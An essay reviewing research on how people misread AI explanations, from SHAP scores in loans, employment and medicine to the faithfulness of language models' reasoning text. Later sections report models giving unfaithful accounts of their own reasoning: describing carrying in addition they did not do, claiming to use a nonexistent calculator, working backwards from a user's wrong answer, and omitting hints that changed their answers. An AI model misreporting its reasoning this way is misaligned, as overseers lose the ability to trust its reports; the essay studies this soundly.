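The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The original experiments were about everyday things such as bicycles and rainbows. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP scores. They supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 took part online unsupervised.

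Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk that each borrower would default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants could also view more requests and try invented ones. They then rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7, and rated it again after writing down how the system worked, after taking a test, and after seeing their results.

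The supervised group's average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they wrote their explanations, and to 3.73 by the end. The online group's average stayed close to 4.75 until they saw their test results, then fell to 3.64. The test asked both groups to predict the system's output for new borrowers. Out of eight questions, the supervised group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86.

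Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed how some of them went wrong. They inferred rules from a few striking cases, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risks, and missed that another input, such as gender, had also contributed. Some assumed that an input would always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the system illogical when it didn't. These are mistakes about the whole model based on explanations of single cases, and they don't involve any belief about why people default.

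The SHAP scores may not be the main reason participants overrated their understanding. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, so the scores added less than half a point. Every group saw scores before taking the test, so it is unclear how much the scores helped or misled anyone. Most people would probably rate their understanding lower after learning that they had got fewer than three out of eight questions right. The drop in the supervised group's ratings when they wrote their explanations is better evidence, because nobody had yet told them they were wrong.

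An overseer who has the wrong idea of what rule a system follows may look for its errors in the wrong places. For example, one who thinks a lending system treats all self-employed rural borrowers as high risks might check those cases carefully and overlook an unfair effect of gender.

### Asking directly about causes

None of these experiments asked people what would happen if someone changed a fact in the real world. Xuan and colleagues came closest in 2026, when they asked what an applicant could change to get a higher score, but that is still a question about the prediction. Many people evidently want to know what to do. When participants with SHAP scores asked the chat program questions that the scores couldn't answer, they asked most often about what the applicant should change.

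There is some direct evidence that readers interpret feature attribution scores as claims about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* found published papers that use these scores to argue that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. These examples don't show how often readers make that mistake or what would prevent it.

Bauer and colleagues' property study could be adapted to test whether SHAP values lead experts to treat associations as effects. For each attribute, experts would estimate how much more flats with the attribute cost on average, and how much the price of a given flat would change if somebody changed only that attribute. If SHAP values for the Green vote raised both estimates equally, the experts would be treating an association as an effect. If only the first estimate rose, they would have learned about prices without making that mistake.

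The researchers could also vary what the scores measure. *FADO* (2026) introduces a method that estimates the effect of intervening on each feature in tabular data, and its rankings differ noticeably from those of the usual attribution methods. One group of experts could see ordinary SHAP values and another estimated effects, each with an accurate label. If both groups gave the same answers about what would happen to the price of a flat, the labels would have failed to make the experts treat the two kinds of score differently.

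## Explanations in professional and scientific use

Participants in the experiments on feature attributions made their decisions as part of a study. By contrast, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2023), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union who saw SHAP values in their ordinary work.

### Counsellors at an employment service

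When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor at this service has to judge how likely that person is to stay involuntarily out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a model gave counsellors in six job centres a risk score for each candidate and a rating of low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. In three centres, chosen at random, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that influenced the rating most according to SHAP. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw only the score and the rating. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed and checked whether the counsellors' final ratings had been right.

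Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs about unemployment from which ratings counsellors changed at the centres without SHAP, rather than asking them directly. These counsellors tended to lower the ratings of college-educated candidates, whereas the model tended to give these candidates a higher risk. College education was the only feature on which the counsellors and the model clearly disagreed.

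The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six features, final ratings were 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the centres with SHAP than in the others. When it was among them, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points.

Most of the further loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. Among candidates with similar scores in the centres without SHAP, overrides were right about 27 percentage points more often when college education would have been on the list than when it would not. In the centres with SHAP, the difference was only about 5 points. (Both figures are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression.) Counsellors who disagreed with the model about a graduate therefore seem to have had fairly good reasons when they saw no explanation and worse ones when they did.

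Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution". On their account, the display draws attention to the feature that conflicts with the counsellor's belief and away from others that matter. The results fit that account, but they also fit explanations that don't involve beliefs about causes. The display may have reminded counsellors that the candidate had a degree, which they already thought was a good sign, or it may have made them trust the model less in general.

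A third possibility is closer to mistaking an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. A counsellor who reads that college education raised the risk score may think this means that degrees keep people out of work, find that absurd, and reject the rating. But graduates can be at higher risk than other people with similar records even if a degree helps everyone who gets one. The confidence ratings are slight evidence against this possibility. When college education was displayed, counsellors who overrode the model became less confident in their decision, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. They should have become more confident if they thought they had found an absurd mistake. To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers would have had to ask counsellors why they changed a rating.

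The p-value of below .001 also makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers assigned whole centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if their choice had produced the largest loss of the 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. Many of the candidates also looked for work during the pandemic, when lowering a rating was more likely to turn out to be a mistake.

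Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, had already used the same experiment to study confidence. They identified the seven features that best accounted for counsellors' final ratings, including age and whether the person's last contract had ended, and called them "strong causes" in the counsellors' minds. SHAP raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of these features were displayed than when none were, but by only 0.03 points more than when up to two were displayed.

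The term "strong causes" overstates the finding, because these features only correlate with a rating. The counsellors also saw the model's rating before giving their own, so the list partly describes the model, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. However, they found a similar effect, of between 0.10 and 0.27 points, with features that led counsellors to override the model, which is better evidence. A counsellor who sees her own reasons in the display may feel that she has a second opinion, but her agreement with the model is weaker evidence if both rely on the same few facts than if they rely on different ones.

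The 2022 paper also warns that a counsellor who learns from SHAP that being over 56 contributed to a high rating could easily conclude that being over 56 causes long-term unemployment. The experiment did not test whether any counsellor drew that conclusion.

### Data scientists

Data scientists might be harder to mislead because they build models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five had SHAP to help them understand it. The other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can look at the curves directly.

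The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd, and on average participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

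One participant wrote of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test was a sensible check, but it could not reveal an error in the data itself. The model and the explanation matched the data, so all three were wrong about people. To catch the error, the participant would have had to ask why anyone's income should jump at 38 and drop again at 39.

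Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready to deploy.

Some participants defended the model with stories about the world. One approved of its higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another, who was shown the rearranged labels, wrote that the explanation made "actual sense". People can think of such a story for almost any chart, so having one is poor evidence that a model is sound. However, the participants knew this was an exercise and might have been more careful with a model they were responsible for.

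### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Scientists also train models to predict something and then use them to explain it. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes the mistake of doing this without considering what was sacrificed to make the model predict well. Del Giudice counts accurate descriptions of patterns as explanations, so researchers can commit the fallacy without making any claim about causes.

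Many methods deliberately distort a model to improve its predictions on new data. Suppose two brain regions are both larger in men, and their sizes are correlated. A method that penalises a model for every input it uses will tend to keep one region and drop the other, because the second adds little to the prediction. Which one it keeps may depend on a few people in the sample. A researcher who reads the result as a list of sex differences will wrongly conclude that the dropped region does not differ.

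Del Giudice finds this reasoning in a study that predicted people's sex from the shape of their cortex with 97% accuracy. The study drew conclusions about where the main differences between male and female brains lie directly from the model's weights. But its method assumed that only a few regions matter, so it would have tended to produce a map with few regions anyway.

Other researchers made the opposite inference. They trained five models on the same brain volumes, and the models predicted sex about equally well but relied on different regions. The researchers concluded that there do not seem to be universal male and female types of brain. But different models often use different inputs to predict the same thing equally well, even when the underlying pattern is stable. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. Del Giudice stresses that both conclusions could still be true, but the models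 don't support them.

Explanation tools can give conflicting explanations of even a single model, which adds to the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically.

Someone can avoid this fallacy and still mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. The formula that predicted pay from schooling and rent had no such distortion, but someone could have read its coefficient on rent as an effect of rent on pay.

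### "Protective" factors in medical papers

Epidemiologists call a similar mistake with ordinary regressions the "Table 2 fallacy". A study estimating the effect of one drug usually has to adjust for factors such as age and smoking, and its second table often lists a coefficient for each. The fallacy is to read all of these coefficients as causal effects, although the researchers chose the adjustments only to estimate the drug's effect. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) points out that people are less likely to do this with black-box models, which have no readable coefficients, but that measures of variable importance bring the problem back. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) also lists unjustified causal interpretation as a common error.

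Three medical papers from spring 2026 describe SHAP values differently. In *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting brain metastasis in breast cancer*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 154,193 patients from SEER, a US cancer registry. They report that SHAP "highlighted surgery as the primary protective factor" against the cancer spreading to the brain, and suggest that surgery may help by controlling the original tumour.

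Their own figures suggest another reason. The odds of a brain metastasis were about one fiftieth as high among patients who had surgery, which works out at roughly 3% of patients without surgery and fewer than 0.1% of patients with it. Operating on the breast is very unlikely to make that much difference. Surgeons are less likely to operate on the breast when the cancer has already spread, and SEER records brain metastasis at diagnosis, before any operation. Surgery is then largely a consequence of the outcome, as rent was a consequence of pay. Wang and colleagues list selection bias and unmeasured factors such as genetic mutations as limitations, but not how doctors decide who has surgery.

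Tang, Liu and Dong (2026) make the causal reading part of their method in *Unveiling the non-linear synergistic effects of smoking and aging on cataract-AMD comorbidity*. Their model identifies patients who have both cataract and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. In explaining how to interpret SHAP, they write that values below zero "indicated a protective effect", and they apply this to mild clouding of the lens. But a cataract is a clouding of the lens, so on this reading a mild cataract protects people from having a cataract together with macular degeneration. The negative score means only that patients with mild clouding are less likely to be in the group with both diseases. Later in the paper, they call for further research to establish causality.

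By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, write that positive SHAP values raise the predicted value and negative ones lower it. Their model uses data from 829 patients to predict whether a liver abscess will return. They state twice that they distinguish associations from causes. Diabetes gets a lower score than they might have expected, and they explain this as a fact about the model, suggesting that the model's data show only whether patients have diabetes, not how well they control it.

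However, Zhang and colleagues also give a causal mechanism for most of the nine inputs in their discussion. For example, they write that diabetes raises the risk of recurrence by weakening the immune system. They cite other research for these mechanisms, so the claims may well be right. But a reader who finds them next to a SHAP ranking could easily think the ranking supports them. Zhang and colleagues are more careful about treatment. They recommend that doctors follow guidelines and monitor high-risk patients closely, rather than blindly prolonging treatment.

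These three papers, all from one publisher's journals, cannot show how common each kind of wording is. There seems to be no systematic count. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, but the 105 works it analyses were chosen for their contribution to theory, so they could not provide such a count either.

Even a good count of such wording would not show what researchers believe, because medical researchers routinely call any factor that goes with a lower risk "protective", and many of them know that it may not be a cause. Wang and colleagues use the word for their ordinary regression results too. The convention is still risky, because readers may not share it, and Gershman and Ullman's experiments suggest that people readily infer a cause from a statement about risk. To find out what doctors conclude from "protective factor",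 researchers would have to ask them whether more surgery would lead to fewer brain metastases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known warning about treating patients on the basis of such a pattern comes from a 1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their methods produced human-readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

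The rule correctly described the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients with asthma died in intensive care, that 20% would have died at home, and that 10% of other patients died. A model that gives patients with asthma a 5% risk is accurate. But if a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home, the hospital will send patients with asthma home first, and 20% of them will die because they no longer receive the care that kept their risk low.

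*The risks of risk assessment* makes the general point that a prediction can mislead people about treatment even if nobody misreads a coefficient. A doctor who saw only the 5% figure, without an explanation, could also have sent the patient home. An explanation helped in this case, because the researchers noticed the rule when it contradicted what doctors knew. They decided against a neural network that was more accurate than the alternatives, partly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model to the data, the asthma pattern appeared again, and they pointed out that experts could correct the curve by hand.

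The explanation also contradicted what counsellors at the employment service believed about graduates. Overruling the model would have saved lives in the hospital, but it made decisions worse in the job centres. As Wan and colleagues note, an organisation cannot tell in advance whether overruling the model will help or harm. A conflict between an explanation and an expert's belief is a reason to find out what produced the pattern and whether the decision at hand would change it. In the asthma case, the pattern came from intensive care, which was what the hospital was deciding about.

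The pneumonia case shows that an accurate model can contain a pattern that would be deadly as a guide to treatment. It is little evidence of how often doctors would be misled, because we know of it from people who spotted the problem before any patient came to harm. They spotted it because the rule sounded wrong. A doctor who reads "Surgery protects against brain metastasis" has much less reason to ask how the patients who had surgery differed from those who did not, because the claim is plausible.

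## Taking a good argument for the model's own reasoning

People scrutinize a plausible claim about a model as little as they do a plausible claim about a disease. Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and its explanation mentions his earlier convictions. The judge would expect earlier convictions to matter, so she is unlikely to ask whether they affected this prediction. An implausible explanation might have made her look again. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss a judge in this position and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could get.

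Developers can produce plausible explanations without trying to make them faithful. If they train a second program on human-written explanations, it will generate similar ones regardless of what the first program computed. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often fail to say whether they are measuring plausibility or faithfulness, and they rule out several popular ways of measuring faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the correct answer does not measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should look mistaken.

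Even if people make better decisions with the explanations, the explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the ones with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model relied on.

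They also think no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explaining means simplifying. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs, and warn against assuming a method is faithful by design without testing it. That warning applies to reasoning text, which looks like the reasoning itself.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

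A clear example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers examined its model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, traced which patterns activated which others, and suppressed or replaced some of them to see whether the output changed.

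Claude added two numbers using two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The reply gives a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but it incorrectly describes how Claude reached it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people, who often explain their own judgements using the same general knowledge a stranger would use. Someone guessing how Claude added the numbers would probably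 also say that it carried the 1.

Claude gave this explanation after the fact, since it had output only the number before the researchers asked. If it had written out the carrying first, it might well have used it to get the answer. The researchers also looked at cases where Claude wrote out its reasoning. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its text matched the internal activity, which included a step for the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

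In another version of the cosine problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested a wrong answer of 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. A reader who checked the multiplication would find no error.

Few overseers could investigate a model in this way. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what a model did with prompts of only tens of words. Their method still captured only a fraction of the computation, so the model might have done a calculation they failed to find.

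### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also test reasoning text without looking inside the model. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint in their tests changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

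Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A language model judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The number of parameters a model used for each word was almost unrelated to how often it acknowledged the hint.

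DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, but that is poor evidence that reasoning text has become more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit than the original ones, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the company may have updated the model in the meantime. The kind of hint also mattered a great deal, and so did the way of scoring:

| What the hint was | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the keyword-based method |
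|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword-based method accepted any text containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The single judge had to decide in every case whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. The two methods differ most when the hint is the professor's opinion. Texts that mention the professor without relying on him could account for much of this difference. For example, a model could write that the professor favours B but that it will work through the question independently, and then arrive at B. An overseer would wrongly find that more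 reassuring than no mention of the professor at all.

An overseer who reads only the final answer learns much less. By a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases, with the hint mentioned only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of them and nowhere in 11.8%. Young calls this suppression, which overstates the evidence. The prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to say what had influenced them, and a short answer leaves most things out.

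These tests also have to assume that the hint caused the switch. With only three wrong options, a model whose answers vary will sometimes choose the hinted one even if the hint had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. Even then, a good score shows only that the text mentioned one influence the researchers had planted, not that the rest of the text is true.

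### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

An overseer could instead ask the model for a counterfactual explanation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, the model replies that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. The doctor can easily check this claim by starting a new conversation and entering the same patient's details with a blood pressure of 110.

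The researchers ran this check on seven models. They used small sets of cases, such as every combination of age and education for predicting income, and had each model predict every case, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. When they asked for a counterfactual about income, 97% of the models' replies were true on average, but many were useless. Asked what would raise its estimate of a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 model gave the largest house in the set (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. That would have changed the estimate, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model values houses.

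When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of true replies for income fell to 36%. The models usually changed too little. Across all the sets, they found the smallest change only about 15% of the time. For one model, the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, and 91% of the false counterfactuals were false under every wording, so random variation did not explain the errors. A doctor who believed a false counterfactual like these would be wrong about the model, even though the number was precise and sounded sensible.

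*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models of different sizes, all from older families. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, and then tried to edit it so that its own classification would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to name the main reasons for a classification before editing the text made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often.

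A model can pass this test without any information about its own workings. If a review calls a film terrible, anyone can guess that replacing "terrible" with "great" will change how a program classifies the review. To find out whether models have more information about themselves than a stranger would, researchers need to compare the models' answers with strangers' answers, as in Nisbett and Wilson's job application study.

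### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They think hint tests are becoming less useful because the hints seldom mislead newer models. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as heart disease, staff leaving a company and moral dilemmas.

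For each pair, an observer saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. These observers were other language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers. In that paper's tests with model observers, reasons a model gave after answering helped slightly more than its step-by-step reasoning.

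Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer but had no information about how the first model reached it. The average score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3 models, with drops of a similar size in the other families. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the differences are consistent enough to support this. But the other model's explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the family.

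These explanations are useful mostly because models tend to decide for reasons another model would expect. They help an overseer as long as this remains true, but they will help her least when the model has done something nobody would expect, which is when she needs them most.

The study also found that 5% to 15% of all explanations misled all five observers, and about 6% to 9% did for the larger companies' models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Most people would accept the stated principle as a respectable reason, and a reviewer who saw only the first case would have no grounds to suspect that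 the pedestrians' sex had made the difference.

Some unpredictability is unavoidable because many models do not always give the same answer to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. A reviewer who asks the model to explain itself may therefore be testing a slightly different system from the one that gave the original advice.

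### Which sentence the next one depends on

The tests so far compare what a model writes with what it does. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether people can tell from reasoning text how the model used it. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving school arithmetic problems, and judged whether a sentence was a cause by the effect of removing it.

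Let q be the problem and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the sentences of the text. M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) is the sentence that the model writes next when it has the problem and all the earlier sentences. An earlier sentence s꜀ is then a cause of sₜ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers deleted s꜀, left everything else in place and let the model write the next sentence again. They turned off the random element in the model's choice of words, so that any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model judged how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They never deleted the sentence just before sₜ, because the model would simply have written it again.

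Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. For each, they read a problem and the model's reasoning up to a certain sentence, then judged removing which of four earlier sentences would change it. Exactly one option was correct, and they saw the start of the changed sentence as a hint. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

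People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that people had a consistent idea of how the text worked and that it often misled them. Their agreement also suggests this, since on half of the questions at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time. If several reviewers agree about how a model used its reasoning text, their agreement is therefore little extra evidence that they are right.

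The researchers conclude that these models use language very differently from people. One of their own examples makes that conclusion less worrying for overseers. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks how many metres he runs in total. The model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are:

- a remark that James is doing sprints
- a sentence repeating the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres
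- "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- a sentence proposing to understand the components first

The correct answer is the third, although most readers would probably choose the second because it contains the number. Without the third, the model's next sentence begins, "So first, maybe I should find".

The sentence with the 60 metres fails the test partly because the model can still read the number in the problem, which the researchers left in place. Removing one of two copies of a fact may change nothing even if the model was using that copy, so this test, like any that removes one thing at a time, can miss causes that have a backup. In another question, most participants thought that a sentence about multiplying 20 sheep by four depended on an earlier statement that one city had four times as many sheep as another. Removing that statement had no effect, but the text repeats the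 fact just before the multiplication.

The test also measures only the effect on the next sentence. Without "let me break this down", the model takes a slightly different route, but it would presumably still find that James runs 540 metres. A linguist or an engineer may want to know that such a phrase affects the text, but someone reviewing advice about a loan wants to know what would change the recommendation, and a phrase that affects only the order of the sentences would not change it.

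The experiment shows that people can't reconstruct the path a model took by reading its text as they would read a colleague's notes. It leaves open whether they would do equally badly at identifying which facts the answer depended on. They would probably do well on simple arithmetic, since a model can only get such problems right if its answer depends on the 60 metres and the two threes. On a question of judgement, where many facts could support the same recommendation, they would have much less evidence of which ones the model's answer depended on.

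### Errors that readers miss

A reviewer might ignore how the model reached its advice and check only the argument it gives. That works only if people notice when an argument is flawed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one everyday situation, presented in a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

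Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added a detail that was not in the picture or text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and would trust the system with similar cases.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
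|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed 39.4% of the omissions, and even that figure overstates their ability to detect them, because 15.5% also reported an error where there was none. Omissions also matter most for the world-to-model misreading, because a text that leaves out a hint or a bias can be consistent and accurate in everything it includes. Participants in the experiment could compare the reasoning with the picture, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the user revealed a preference earlier in the conversation has nothing to compare the text with. The researchers also found that omissions were the most common fault in untampered reasoning from six models.

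Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. It had no significant effect on their agreement or trust. Some of the drop in reports may reflect a general reluctance to object to confident writing, which would also prevent a few false alarms.

Park and colleagues conclude that people often judge a system by whether they agree with its verdict, whatever the flaws in its reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but the table doesn't support "whatever the flaws", since contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about one point on a seven-point scale. The participants may also have been more alert to errors than people who read a model's reasoning at work, who are seldom asked whether it contains a mistake. Participants answered the question about errors before they rated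 their trust, and looking for an error may have lowered that trust.

### Filling in a heatmap

Explanations in pictures leave even more for the reader to fill in. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected a system's output, so it shows where the system found something but not what it found. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch low in one lung, and the heatmap is brightest there. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia from the patch will naturally assume that the system did the same. But it might have responded to a piece of medical equipment in the same area, or to a difference in brightness caused by the hospital's machine. The heatmap that traced a cancer label to the patient's eyeball was unusually helpful because the location itself was wrong.

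This worry is reasonable, but no experiment seems to have directly asked doctors what they thought a system had detected in a highlighted area. The nearest evidence is about whether explanations help people recognise bad systems. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they had help from a deliberately biased system that explained its outputs, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The clinicians may have read their own reasons into the explanations, or followed the system without paying much attention to the explanations. Afroogh and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as ones that contained no useful information.

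Celar and Byrne's participants give better evidence that people fill gaps this way, though not with pictures. They kept predicting that an app would agree with common knowledge about alcohol even after it had contradicted that knowledge 16 times. A radiologist who works with a system that is usually right will rarely see such a contradiction. Researchers could test what she believes about the system by showing her X-rays with only the cloudy patch and others with only the equipment, then asking her to predict the system's output for each rather than give her own diagnosis.

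### When a model needs its reasoning text

Some researchers reply that reasoning text can be useful to overseers even if it does not mirror everything the model computes. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that such text may still give good warning of unsafe behaviour. This reply is most convincing for tasks that a model can't do without writing. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each word it generates. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it needs those results, changing one of them should change the answer, and the text contains part of the computation.

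How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between kinds of task. Hint tests are easy in this respect, because a model that has read that the answer is B can output B without any reasoning, so whatever it writes in between may have no effect on the answer. A model that fails to mention a hint in a multiple-choice test might still have to write down the main steps of a complicated plan, and an overseer could catch it there.

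The argument therefore holds for the intermediate results of long calculations. If a model has to work out twelve monthly figures before it can add them up, a reviewer who finds an error in the figure for March has probably found an error that affected the total. In such cases, checking the written reasoning also checks how the model reached its answer. But much of the advice that overseers review doesn't require a long calculation. A model can read a family's file and output "high risk" without writing anything first, and any reasons it does write may have had no effect on the score.

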